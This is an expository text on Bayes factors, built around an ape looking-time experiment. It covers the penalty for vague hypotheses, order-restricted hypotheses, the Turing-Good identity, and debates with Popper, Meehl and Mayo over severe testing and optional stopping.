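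A hypothesis that fits the data well at one setting can still give them a low probability on average. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 4 times in 10 flips. This result has probability 0.21 if the coin is fair. A rival hypothesis sets the probability of heads at n/10, where n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. With n = 4, the result has probability 0.25, higher than under the fair coin, but the rival's average over all eight settings is only 0.11. Extending the range of n to 10 adds two settings that fit very badly, and the average falls to 0.09.

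### The price of vagueness when the vague hypothesis is true

The Bayes factor can favour H0 over a broad hypothesis until the sample is large, even when H0 is false. Suppose exactly 60 per cent of the apes look at the target, however many apes researchers test. H1 allows a θ of 0.6, but H0 does not.

| Number of apes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for H1 against H0 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
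| Bayes factor for θ = 0.6 against H0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 56 |

The evidence for the false hypothesis, H0, grows until the sample reaches 20 apes. It then shifts toward H1, but does not favor H1 over H0 until there are more than 100 apes. From the start, the evidence favors the hypothesis that names the right value.

In 2022 Huisman objected to this dip. He held that the expected evidence for a true alternative should increase steadily with sample size, and he concluded that the Bayes factor is not a valid measure of evidence. *This behavior strikes us as ideal*, a reply, attributes the dip to the alternative's relatively wide prior distribution. It argues that the dip follows from probability theory and that the intuition against it is mistaken. It adds that researchers could never find evidence for a true null hypothesis if alternatives were not penalised for their spread. The arithmetic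 supports this last point, because without the penalty H1 would always score as well as its best-fitting value, and no data could favour H0 over it. Huisman's complaint has more force against the choice of such a wide alternative, since hardly anyone who expects a θ near 0.6 would give equal weight to 0.05.

### Fit over complexity

Many scientific predictions specify a direction or a range rather than a single value. Such a prediction restricts a broader hypothesis, as H+ restricts H1, and its Bayes factor against the broader hypothesis follows a simple rule.

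Let c be the share of H1's prior distribution that lies in the permitted region, and f the share of its posterior distribution that lies there. H+ keeps the weights that H1 gives to the region and divides them by c, so that they add up to 1 again. The marginal likelihood of H+ is therefore the part of H1's average that comes from the region, divided by c. By Bayes' rule, that part is f times the whole average. Hence

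BF+1 = f / c

In *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, Mulder (2026) calls f the *relative fit* and c the *relative complexity* of the restricted hypothesis. Since f cannot exceed 1, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/c. The table gives f and c for four restrictions of H1, after 17 looks in 22.

| Permitted values of θ | Prior share c | Posterior share f | Bayes factor against H1 | Highest possible |
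|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (H+) | 0.5 | 0.995 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.641 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0 to 0.5 (H−) | 0.5 | 0.0053 | 1/94 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.000216 | 1/926 | 5 |

H+ has almost reached its maximum lead over H1. Under H1 it is now nearly certain that θ is above 0.5, so further apes could add next to nothing to that lead, even if every one of them looked at the target. Predicting the right direction can raise the Bayes factor by a factor of 2 at most when the prior distribution is symmetric, but predicting the wrong one can lower it by any factor. The hypothesis that θ is between 0.6 and 0.8 has a higher maximum than H+ because its range is narrower. It has gained more so far, though a third of the posterior distribution already lies outside that range.

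Predictions about several quantities at once can rule out more. Mulder reanalyses an experiment on how strongly people feel that a female job applicant suffered discrimination. The hypothesis is that a respondent's identification with feminism and awareness of stigma both increase this feeling, and that identification with feminism has the larger effect. This can be written as β1 > β2 > 0, where β1 is the effect of identification with feminism and β2 is the effect of stigma awareness. For two unrelated effects with symmetric priors of equal width, c would be 1/8. Mulder's prior accounts for the correlation between the two estimates, so c is 0.102 and the Bayes factor against the unrestricted hypothesis can be at most about 10. In data on German attitudes to immigrants, the same ordering for education and social class has a c of 0.087 and a maximum Bayes factor of about 11.

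A higher Bayes factor for the restricted hypothesis does not make it more probable than the broader one. If we treat H1 as a claim that includes H+, H+ can never be the more probable of the two, because any θ between 0.5 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. Software that gives all hypotheses equal prior probabilities can produce results that violate this rule. In Mulder's discrimination example, under one standard prior distribution, an analyst who tests the ordering against the null hypothesis and the remaining possibilities gets a probability of 0.46 for the ordering. An analyst who tests only whether either effect differs from zero gets 0.19 for that weaker claim.

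Mulder solves this by making the prior probability of a restricted hypothesis proportional to c. The prior odds of H+ to H1 are then 1 to 2, and the Bayes factor of 1.99 raises them to 0.995, which is f. The factor 1/c in the Bayes factor cancels the factor c in the prior odds. The Bayes factor still measures how well the restriction predicted the data, so Mulder recommends reporting it alongside the posterior probabilities.

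### Occam's razor without counting parameters

The penalty for spreading out predictions is often called the *Bayesian Occam's razor*, after the principle, named for William of Ockham, that the simpler of two explanations is preferable, other things being equal. The penalty applies even when the two hypotheses have equal prior probabilities, so it does not depend on a belief that the world is simple.

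The word "simple" is misleading, because the penalty does not depend on the number of parameters. H+ and H1 both have one parameter, θ, and H+ still gains a factor of nearly 2 when the direction is right. *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Order-Constrained Models in Contingency Tables* (2018) notes that the Bayes factor penalises the larger of two parameter spaces even when both have the same dimension. AIC and BIC, two other popular criteria for choosing between models, measure how well the best-fitting values match the data and subtract a penalty based on the number of parameters. For 17 looks in 22, the best-fitting value is 0.773 under both H+ and H1, so the two hypotheses get the same AIC and the same BIC.

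A hypothesis with more parameters can have the advantage. Suppose someone proposes that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans each have their own θ, and that all three values lie between 0.7 and 0.8. This hypothesis has three parameters to H1's one, but it concentrates its predictions around 16 or 17 looks and gives 17 of 22 a probability of about 0.19, more than four times that under H1. A parameter that does not affect the predictions leaves the average probability of the data unchanged, because every setting of it gives the data the same probability.

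So the Bayes factor penalises the spread of a hypothesis's predictions, and that spread depends on the prior distribution. Widening the prior of H1 makes its predictions less precise without changing its form, which is why statisticians argue so much about how wide a prior should be.

### The average Bayes factor for a false hypothesis is 1

In the table of gains and losses, the 23 Bayes factors for θ = 2/3 add up to 23. The eight gains contribute 21.4 and the fifteen losses 1.6. Under H1 all 23 counts are equally probable, so the average Bayes factor for θ = 2/3, over data that H1 generates, is exactly 1.

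This is no coincidence. Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024), in *A Good check on the Bayes factor*, give a short proof of the general rule, which Good credited to Turing. To average BF10 over the data that H0 generates, we multiply each possible value of BF10 by the probability of the corresponding outcome under H0:

Σ P(k | H0) × [P(k | H1) / P(k | H0)] = Σ P(k | H1) = 1

The terms P(k | H0) cancel, leaving the total probability under H1, which is 1. The proof holds for any sample size and any prior distribution, provided H0 gives nonzero probability to every outcome that H1 allows. *B-B plot* (2026) calls the result "rather surprising", because a Bayes factor of 1 means no evidence, and one would expect the average to drift towards 0 as evidence for H0 accumulates.

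Under H0, most Bayes factors drift towards 0, but a few enormous ones keep the average BF10 at 1. With 22 apes, there are 23 possible counts, and each contributes its probability multiplied by its BF10, which is 1/23, to that average. The most common count, 11 apes looking at the target, has probability 0.168 and a BF10 of 0.26. All 22 apes would look at the target in about one in 4.2 million experiments, but BF10 would then be about 182,000, so the product is again 1/23.

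Good proposed using the rule to check software. A researcher can simulate many data sets under one hypothesis, compute the Bayes factor in favor of the other for each, and check whether the average is close to 1. When Sekulovski and colleagues tried this with coin tosses, 100,000 simulated experiments under H1 gave an average BF01 very close to 1. Under H0, with 50 or 100 tosses, the average BF10 settled at values other than 1 because the rare extreme results never occurred. With 100 tosses, more than half of the true average comes from counts below 29 or above 71, which occur about once in 100,000 experiments. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) also identifies these heavy tails as the weakness of such checks. It argues for a related identity that uses the square root of the Bayes factor, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

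BF10 averages 1 when H0 is true, which limits how often the data can strongly favour H1. If BF10 were 10 or more in over a tenth of experiments under H0, those experiments alone would push the average above 1, since no Bayes factor is negative. By the same reasoning, the probability that BF10 is k or more under H0 is at most 1/k for any positive k, so a BF10 of 100 or more occurs at most 1 per cent of the time.

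The bound is usually higher than the actual probability. For the BF10 of 6.92 in experiment 2, the bound is 14 per cent, whereas the probability under H0 of a result at least as favourable to H1 is 1.7 per cent. But the bound still holds if a researcher checks the results after every ape and stops at a favourable moment. Under H0, each look by an ape at a target or distractor multiplies BF10 by a factor that averages 1. After one look at the target, for example, the next look multiplies BF10 by 4/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. BF10 therefore behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. In the 1930s the mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance of such a fortune ever growing k-fold is at most 1/k.

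The guarantee against misleading evidence for H0 is weaker than it looks. The average BF01 is 1 when "H1 is true", which here means that θ is drawn from H1's prior distribution and the data are then generated from that θ. If θ is in fact 0.55, H0 is false, but the average BF01 with 22 apes is about 2.6. Small effects produce misleading evidence for H0 more often than the bound suggests, because H1's prior gives them little weight.

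The ordinary average also does not show how differently a precise and a vague hypothesis fare. Good preferred the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he called the *weight of evidence*, because equal evidence for and against a hypothesis cancels out on that scale. The average weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative. For θ = 2/3 against H1 with 22 apes, the average log Bayes factor is 0.93 if θ = 2/3 is true and −4.36 if H1 is true. The hypothesis θ = 2/3 therefore typically gains by a factor of 2.5 in the first case and loses by a factor of 78 in the second.

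### When a hypothesis entails the outcome

Some hypotheses leave nothing to chance. If a hypothesis H entails an event E, the probability of E given H is 1, and Bayes' rule reduces to

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

When H entails E, learning E multiplies the probability of H by 1/P(E), where P(E) is the average probability of E under H and all its rivals, weighted by their prior probabilities. The less probable E was beforehand, the more H gains. The result can never exceed 1, because H cannot be more probable than something it entails.

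Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that every ape always looks at the target, θ = 1, and 0.8 to H1. The first hypothesis entails that all 22 looks will be at the target. The overall probability of that result is 0.2 + 0.8/23 = 0.235, so observing it would multiply the probability of θ = 1 by 4.3 and raise it to 0.85. The hypothesis also entails that at least one ape looks at the target. But the overall probability of this is 0.965, so learning only this would raise the probability of θ = 1 to just 0.207. The actual count of 17 reduces the probability of θ = 1 to zero.

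A theory that correctly predicts a rare event can therefore gain far more than one that predicts a common event. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 earthquakes in a region exceeds magnitude 6.0, and that a theory with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 entails that the next one will. If it does, the theory's probability rises about 900-fold, to 9 per cent. If the theory had instead entailed that the next earthquake would be below 6.0, success would have multiplied its probability by about 1.001.

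### How people judge bold and timid predictions

In experiments published in 2002, two psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether people reward predictions of rare events even when the predictions fail. They asked 105 students to imagine two classmates who both claim to predict the future. One predicts that the next person to enter the room will be under 6 feet 8 inches tall, and the other predicts over 6 feet 8. The person turns out to be 6 feet 7. When asked which classmate was the better predictor, 56 per cent of the students chose the one who was wrong. Among students who also had to explain their choice, almost 40 per cent chose the wrong one. When the psychologists lowered all the heights by a foot, so that both predictions were ordinary, few students preferred the classmate who was wrong.

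In a second experiment, 113 students judged which of two theories about earthquakes was more likely to be true. One predicted an earthquake above 6.0 in a region where only 1 in 1,000 is that strong, and the other predicted one below 6.0. The earthquake measured 5.9. The theory whose prediction failed was still the choice of 54 per cent of the students, or 43 per cent when they had to explain their choice. Relatively few chose the failed theory when the threshold was 2.0, which half of the region's earthquakes exceed, and the earthquake measured 1.9.

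The psychologists argue that Bayes' rule can justify the students' choice, even though it looks like a simple mistake. Their argument depends on reading a prediction as a probability distribution rather than a flat assertion. In a separate survey of 75 people, 79 per cent read the earthquake predictions this way. On this reading, "below 6.0" spreads its probability over a wide range of ordinary magnitudes, most of them far below 6.0, while "above 6.0" concentrates its probability close to the threshold. Suppose the timid theory gives 98 per cent of its probability to magnitudes below 6.0, and the bold theory gives 69 per cent to magnitudes above it. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of one unit of magnitude, 5.9 is about five times as probable under the bold theory as under the timid one.

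Some of the evidence for this reading comes from a third experiment, which asked participants which classmate was more confident. Among those who saw the extreme heights, 52 per cent chose the one who predicted "under 6 feet 8" and 17 per cent chose the other. Among those who saw the ordinary heights, 53 per cent thought both were equally confident.

The same reasoning explains why people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. In one example, two judges estimate what the US government spent on education in 1987. One answers $20 to 40 billion, the other answers $18 to 20 billion, and the true figure is $22.5 billion. Most people in earlier research preferred the second judge. If each judge's range expresses only about 42 per cent confidence, which is close to how often people's ranges contain the truth, the second judge gave the true figure a probability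 about 1.7 times as high. If the ranges expressed 98 per cent confidence, the first judge would have given it the higher probability.

The analysis shows that the students' preference can be rational, but not that they reasoned this way. The psychologists worked it out after seeing the results of the first two experiments. It also depends on knowing the actual magnitude. If someone reported only that the earthquake was below 6.0, the evidence would favour the theory that gave this outcome a probability of 98 per cent over the one that gave it 31 per cent. A student who reads "above 6.0" as a certainty should reject the bold theory outright, because on that reading it gave a magnitude of 5.9 a probability of zero.

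Blanchard and colleagues tested the penalty for flexibility more directly, using hypotheses with explicit probabilities. In their first experiment, 178 people recruited online played scientists who find a mother and two young of a frog-like species, each with two red spots. The young always inherit the mother's number of spots. The family are either velmos or zorgits, which are equally common. A quarter of velmos have two spots. Zorgits always have two spots in one version, are equally likely to have any number from one to four in another, and are equally likely to have any number from one to 100 in the third. Participants rated the hypotheses on a scale from 1, strongly favouring velmos, to 6, strongly favouring zorgits.

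In the second experiment, a group of children had taken 99 bags of M&Ms and 99 bags of Skittles from one of two pumpkins, and 180 people judged which one. Mrs Miller's pumpkin always held 160 and 140 bags. Mr Miller's held exactly 100 of each, two random numbers of bags between 91 and 100, or two random numbers between 1 and 100. Here a higher rating favours Mr Miller.

| Range of the flexible hypothesis | Bayes factor against it, spots | Mean rating, spots | Bayes factor against it, sweets | Mean rating, sweets |
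|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed value | 0.25 | 4.62 | 0.052 | 4.34 |
| Small range | 1 | 3.95 | 1.04 | 3.39 |
| Large range | 25 | 2.55 | 104 | 2.51 |

Ratings of the flexible hypothesis fell each time its range grew, whether participants were asked which hypothesis was more likely or which was the better explanation. Going from the small to the large range adds no parameters, so a rule that counts parameters would not predict that drop. The results with the sweets also rule out the idea that people judge each hypothesis by its best setting. If Mr Miller's random numbers had both been 99, the children's haul would have been certain, but participants favoured him less as the range widened. Few participants could have calculated the probabilities, and only about one in ten mentioned anything like flexibility when explaining their choice.

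The ratings follow the direction of the Bayes factors more closely than their size. A Bayes factor of 104 produced nearly the same mean rating as one of 25, though a six-point scale leaves little room to express the difference. Blanchard and colleagues also excluded 68 people from the first experiment and 91 from the second for failing a comprehension check, so the results describe people who understood the story.

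People did less well in a task that relied on sight instead of stated probabilities. Piasini and Liu (2025) showed 202 people ten dots scattered around a hidden point on one of two shapes and asked which shape the point was on. They measured how strongly people penalised each kind of complexity, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means as strongly as an ideal Bayesian observer. The average was 4.66 for a shape's number of dimensions, such as a line against a single point, and 0.23 for its size. Participants therefore preferred simpler shapes, as Occam's razor recommends, but penalised extra dimensions far too heavily and extra size far too lightly. A second group of 201 people also preferred simpler shapes, even though they were told to choose whichever shape was closest to the dots.

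## Risky predictions, probability and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper valued theories that forbid many outcomes. Such theories have fewer ways of being true, so they are less probable, and Popper concluded that a method that looks for probable theories will lead scientists to timid ones. Bayes factors fit his preference, because they reward precise predictions that come true. Bayes' rule produces probabilities, so his argument seems to count against it, but only if we confuse how probable a hypothesis is with how much the data have changed its probability.

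### Improbable hypotheses have more to gain

Two of the restrictions of H1 in the previous section show the difference. The claim that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 entails the claim that θ is above 0.5, so no data can make the narrow claim more probable than the broad one. After 17 looks in 22, the broad claim has probability 0.995 and the narrow claim 0.641, but the narrow claim has the larger Bayes factor relative to H1, 3.2 compared with 1.99.

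A scientist who wanted only a high probability could claim that θ lies between 0 and 1. That claim has probability 1 under H1 before and after every experiment, so we can't learn anything about it from an experiment. Popper was right that a claim can be highly probable because it rules out little or nothing, but Bayes' rule doesn't require scientists to seek high probabilities.

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, thought that Popper and the Bayesians give the same practical advice. A Bayesian also wants a theory to entail something improbable, because the theory's probability then rises more when the prediction comes true. A theory that starts with a probability of one half can at most double it, so only an improbable theory can gain a thousandfold. Even after a large gain the theory may still be improbable, like the earthquake theory, whose probability rose from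 1 in 10,000 to 9 per cent.

This argument assumes that the researcher learns only that the prediction came true. Okasha and Thébault, in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?*, show why this matters with an example of five guests who leave their hats by the door at a dinner party. The theory is that every guest will go home in someone else's hat. If the guests pick hats at random, the theory has a probability of 0.37. Learning that the first four have left in other people's hats raises it to 0.83. But suppose we learn that guests 1 and 2 swapped hats and so did guests 3 and 4. The theory's prediction about the first four has still come true, but the fifth guest must have the right hat, so the theory is false.

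The same thing can happen with the apes. Suppose a researcher believes that θ is 0.95 and predicts that most of the 22 apes will look at the target first. This outcome is practically certain if θ is 0.95 and has a probability of 0.416 under H0, so knowing only that it occurred would favour θ = 0.95 by 2.4 to 1. The actual count of 17 has a probability of 0.0034 if θ is 0.95 and 0.0063 under H0, which favours H0 by 1.8 to 1. A marginal likelihood has to be the probability of the full result, because a hypothesis can pass the test its supporters chose and still predict the data badly.

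### Support and evidence

In 1996 the statistician Mark Schervish proposed that if one hypothesis implies another, any measure of support should give the implied hypothesis at least as much support. He showed that p-values break this condition. In experiment 2, the p-value is about 0.017 for the hypothesis that θ is exactly 0.5, and 0.008 for the hypothesis that θ is 0.5 or less. If a larger p-value meant more support, the data would support "exactly 0.5" more than "0.5 or less", although the first implies the second.

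Lavine and Schervish argue in *Bayes Factors: What they are and what they are not* (1999) that Bayes factors have the same flaw. In the ape example, the claim that θ is between 0.6 and 0.8 implies that θ is below 0.8. But if we test each claim against its own negation, using H1's flat weights, the data support the first claim and count against the second.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after 17 of 22 | Bayes factor against its negation |
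|---|---|---|---|
| θ between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.641 | 7.1 |
| θ below 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.695 | 0.57 |

The data are evidence for the narrow claim and against the broad one. But it would be absurd to conclude that we should now believe the narrow claim more than the broad one, and the probabilities in the third column rule out that conclusion.

In an online discussion of Schervish's condition on CTSpedia (2012), a site about clinical research, Peter Bacchetti worked through a similar case in which the data are certain under hypothesis A and have a probability of 0.01 under B. A and B start out equally probable, so the data have a probability of 0.505 under "A or B" and favour A over "A or B" by nearly 2 to 1. The data raise the probability of A and lower that of "A or B", but "A or B" remains slightly more probable than A. Bacchetti wondered whether any measure could satisfy logic in such a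 case.

No measure of change can meet Schervish's condition. A measure that is favourable whenever the data raise a hypothesis's probability and unfavourable whenever they lower it must here favour A and count against "A or B". The posterior probability meets the condition because it measures a hypothesis's level of probability. A hypothesis can be more probable than another and still have gained less from the data, just as the richer of two people may have earned less this year. It helps to call the level *support* and what the data added *evidence*. In *The Bayes' factor*, Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) defend the Bayes factor in the second sense, as a measure of the effect of a piece of evidence on a hypothesis before a court.

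The objection is still good against people who treat a large Bayes factor as the whole case for a hypothesis. They would prefer "between 0.6 and 0.8" to "below 0.8", which cannot be right.

### Predictions that could have failed

Popper thought that a theory earns credit only by surviving tests that might have refuted it. Meehl illustrated the idea with a theory of the weather. Nobody would be impressed if the theory predicted rain sometime in April and it rained. If it correctly predicted rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days, people might call it a lucky coincidence. If it also correctly predicted which 7 days, they would start to take it seriously.

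Suppose the only rival is a forecaster who gives each day a 7 in 30 chance of rain, independently of the other days.

| Forecast | Probability under the rival | Bayes factor if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Some rain in April | 0.9997 | 1.0003 |
| Rain on exactly 7 days | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| Rain on 7 named days and no others | 1 in 12 million | 12 million |

Van Dongen and colleagues retell the story with three rainy days in Turin and count patterns instead. Of the 2^30 possible patterns of wet and dry days, 4,060 have three wet days, and only one has rain on just the three named days. Counting measures how much a forecast rules out, but it treats every pattern as equally plausible. In a desert, a forecast of no rain on any day also allows only one pattern, yet it is very safe. A forecast is risky only if its failure is fairly probable under the rival hypotheses.

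Psychologists often judge a theory by how closely its curve fits the data after they have adjusted its free parameters. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), call this a mistake. They say a reader also needs to know what outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether those outcomes were plausible. They knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three from outside psychology, including Kepler's. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that those three showed good practice, because it was easy to see how the data might have contradicted the theories.

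Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, turned this into a procedure. A theory's *core predictions* are the outcomes that make up most of its prior predictive distribution, say 95 or 99 per cent. A test is strong if some outcomes that are plausible given other knowledge, such as earlier results, lie outside the core predictions. For the hypothesis θ = 2/3 and 22 apes, the smallest set of counts with at least 95 per cent of the probability runs from 11 to 19. If apes look at random, the count will fall outside this set about 42 per cent of the time, so the hypothesis has a real chance of failing. For H1, the corresponding set has to contain 22 of the 23 possible counts, so H1 can hardly fail.

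Van Dongen and colleagues accept this as a minimum but criticise it for not specifying how many plausible outcomes a theory must exclude. They also object to testing a theory on its own, because an outcome outside its core predictions is improbable under the theory but may be even more improbable under every rival.

A decade earlier, Meehl (1967) had raised another worry about psychology. In physics, more precise measurements make a test harder to pass, because a theory usually predicts a particular value. In psychology, a theory usually predicts only that there is some difference, which more precise measurements make easier to find. If the true θ were 0.51, a study of 100,000 apes would almost certainly reject θ = 0.5, and any theory that predicted more looks at the target would pass.

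A failed prediction is not decisive either. Meehl pointed out that researchers derive predictions from a theory together with assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one assumption is false. When apes failed the earlier tests that required a choice about food, they may not have understood false beliefs, or their choices may not have revealed that they did. A Bayes factor has the same limitation because it evaluates the theory and assumptions together.

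### A specific and a vague hypothesis about two treatments

Van Dongen and colleagues want to show that Bayesian statistics can account for severity through the precision of hypotheses. In their invented example, military veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder receive either psychotherapy (treatment A) or the same psychotherapy with doses of the drug MDMA (treatment B). Each treatment has an unknown success rate. An unrestricted model makes all pairs of rates equally likely. Two hypotheses restrict it:

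- The vague hypothesis puts A's success rate between 0 and 0.5, and B's between 0.5 and 1. This is a quarter of the possibilities.
- The specific hypothesis puts A's rate between 0.2 and 0.3, and B's between 0.7 and 0.8. This is 1 per cent of the possibilities.

They suppose that a quarter of the patients recover under A and three quarters under B, which agrees perfectly with both hypotheses.

| | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment |
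|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, specific against unrestricted | 4.37 | 16.53 |
| Bayes factor, vague against unrestricted | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Expected absolute log Bayes factor, specific | 1.61 | 6.32 |
| Expected absolute log Bayes factor, vague | 1.25 | 3.14 |

The specific hypothesis gains more support from 8 patients than the vague one gains from 40, because each hypothesis's Bayes factor against the unrestricted model has an upper limit. The limit is 100 for the specific hypothesis but only 4 for the vague one, whose Bayes factor is already close to 4 with 20 patients per treatment.

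The last two rows give van Dongen and colleagues' measure of how severe a test will be, calculated before anyone has seen a result. For each possible outcome, they take the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, so that evidence in either direction counts equally. They then average these values over all outcomes, weighting each by its overall probability under the two hypotheses being compared. An average of 6.32 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 560 in favour of one hypothesis or the other, and 3.14 to about 23.

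The specific hypothesis scores well on this measure largely because its possible losses are so large. The logarithm of its largest possible gain, 100, is only 4.6, so an average of 6.32 must come in large part from outcomes that count against it. This fits Popper's idea of a severe test quite well. But the measure breaks down when a hypothesis rules out an outcome completely. The loss for the hypothesis θ = 1 would be infinite if even one ape looked at the distractor, so the average is infinite for any number of apes and can't help in choosing how many apes to test.

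Van Dongen and colleagues also recommend a *design analysis*, a calculation of how often a planned study would mislead. They consider a comparison of two groups of 36 people, where the groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations and a Bayes factor above 3 in either direction counts as evidence. When the difference is real, the study gives misleading evidence for the null hypothesis 9.6 per cent of the time, an inconclusive result 55.1 per cent of the time, and evidence for the difference only about 35 per cent of the time. With 190 people per group, misleading evidence for the null hypothesis falls to 0.2 per cent.

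By the same standard, experiment 2 was not a very severe test of H1 against H0. BF10 exceeds 3 if at least 17 or at most 5 apes look first at the target, and it falls below 1/3 if 10, 11 or 12 do.

| Result with 22 apes | If θ = 2/3 | If θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for H1 | 21% | 2% |
| Inconclusive | 64% | 51% |
| Evidence for H0 | 15% | 48% |

If two thirds of all apes would look at the target first, the experiment had only a one in five chance of detecting that preference. On that assumption, the 17 looks that Krupenye and colleagues observed were one of the less likely counts.

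### Mayo's measure of severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses "severity" in a different sense. She objected to the proposal of van Dongen and colleagues in an April 2022 blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, and at length in a journal article three years later. She argues that severity describes how well a particular method with particular data has tested a particular claim, and is not a property of the test itself.

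According to Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the method would very likely have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. Severity is the probability of worse agreement if the claim were false. For the claim that θ is above 0.6, we calculate severity at the borderline value, θ = 0.6, as the probability that fewer than 17 of 22 apes would look at the target.

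| Claim | θ > 0.5 | θ > 0.6 | θ > 0.7 | θ > 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity after 17 of 22 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The data are good grounds for saying that apes favour the target, but poor grounds for saying that more than 80 per cent of them do. A severity of 0.93 describes how the method would behave, not the probability that the claim is true, since Mayo assigns no probabilities to θ. The calculation adds up the probabilities of counts from 0 to 16, none of which occurred, whereas a Bayes factor uses only the probability of the observed count, 17.

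Van Dongen and colleagues criticize this measure with an example Mayo used. A water plant's cooling system discharges water that is normally about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The mean of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1. Mayo's severity is 0.98 for the claim that the true mean is above 150, 0.84 for the claim that it is above 151, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153. Van Dongen and colleagues then suppose that the normal temperature is 100 degrees. The severity of the claim that the mean is above 153 is still 0.16, although the measured mean is now 52 degrees above normal. They argue that countermeasures are obviously needed, and that a measure of evidence must take account of what is normal.

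Mayo replies that the normal temperature is part of the test, which would show an enormous departure from 100 but not that the water has passed 153. If the true mean were exactly 153, the method would give a reading above 152 in 84 per cent of cases, so a rule of inferring "above 153" from a reading of 152 would usually be wrong. She adds that a reading 50 standard errors from normal would make her suspect the thermometer.

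The Bayes factor for a mean of 153 degrees depends on the rival. It is about 10^587 against 100 degrees, 4.5 against 150, exactly 1 against 151 and 0.61 against 152. The first number is huge because 100 fits the data so badly, and 154 would also beat it by a huge margin. Mayo is right that this is no reason to believe in 153 in particular. Countermeasures are still justified, because someone who began with no preference among temperatures would now give a 16 per cent probability to a mean above 153, and the result could be an ecological disaster. A commenter on Mayo's blog post made a similar point, saying that he would stop worrying about severity and seek shelter.

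### Searching for a hypothesis

Mayo mainly objects that a Bayes factor ignores how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. Suppose a clinical trial finds no benefit from a drug. The researchers then search through age groups, occupations and medical histories, and try different measures of benefit, until they find a group of patients who did better on the drug. The data may be much more probable if the drug helps that group than if it does not, which would make the Bayes factor large. But the search was likely to turn up such a group even if the drug did nothing. Mayo compares this kind of search to the Texas marksman who fires at a wall and then draws the target around the bullet holes.

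If apes look at random, a single study like the ape experiment has a 1.7 per cent chance of producing a BF10 of 6.92 or more. Researchers who tested 20 unrelated habits, none of them real, would have a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one Bayes factor that large.

How a Bayesian can answer depends on what the researchers report. Suppose they report all 20 results, and one habit has a BF10 of 6.92 while each of the others has 0.26, the value for an even split. The Bayes factor for the hypothesis that exactly one habit is real, with each equally likely to be the one, is the average of the 20, or 0.59. Together, the results slightly favour the null hypothesis that no habit is real. If the researchers report only the best result, nobody else can do this calculation.

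Mayo considers another Bayesian reply, which is to assign a low prior probability to any hypothesis found by searching. She thinks this misidentifies the problem, because such a hypothesis may be believable, or even true, and the search would still have been a poor way to find out. The averaging in the example partly avoids her criticism, because it changes the hypothesis under test without changing what anyone believes about a particular habit. But a researcher who had cared about that one habit all along would still report 6.92, and Mayo would still want to know about the other 19.

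She also cites the statistician George Barnard, who remarked that there is always a rival hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. In experiment 2, this is the hypothesis that exactly 17 apes had to look at the target. It gives the data a probability of 1, so its Bayes factor against H0 is 159. But before the experiment there were 23 such hypotheses, one for each possible count, and no reason to prefer 17. Weighted equally, they together give every count a probability of 1/23, as H1 does, and their joint Bayes factor against H0 is 6.92.

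### Stopping when the result looks good

Optional stopping means collecting data until the result is favourable. Mayo cites a well-known 1963 warning that a researcher who keeps sampling until a significance test gives p < 0.05 will eventually succeed with probability 1, even if the null hypothesis is true. Users of significance tests must therefore plan and correct for repeated looks at the data. A Bayes factor needs no correction, because the probabilities of the observed data do not depend on why the researcher stopped. Mayo objects that the risk of a wrong conclusion still grows, and that a researcher who ignores the sampling plan can always obtain strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null hypothesis.

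The last claim holds if the researcher resets the alternative to the best-fitting value after each observation. It does not hold when the prior distribution of H1 is fixed in advance, because the 1/k bound then applies however long the researcher keeps collecting data. This contradicts Mayo's claim that the bound covers only pairs of hypotheses that each name a single value. H1 with a fixed prior makes one definite forecast for every sequence of observations, which is all the proof needs.

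Mayo says that error probabilities must be small, not merely limited. The limit for a BF10 of 6.92 is 14 per cent, which is not small. But a researcher who wants to be free to stop collecting data at any time can meet Mayo's demand by requiring a BF10 of at least 20, which limits the probability of being misled under H0 to 5 per cent. This limit can fail if H0 covers several values of θ.

### Rivals that leave possibilities out

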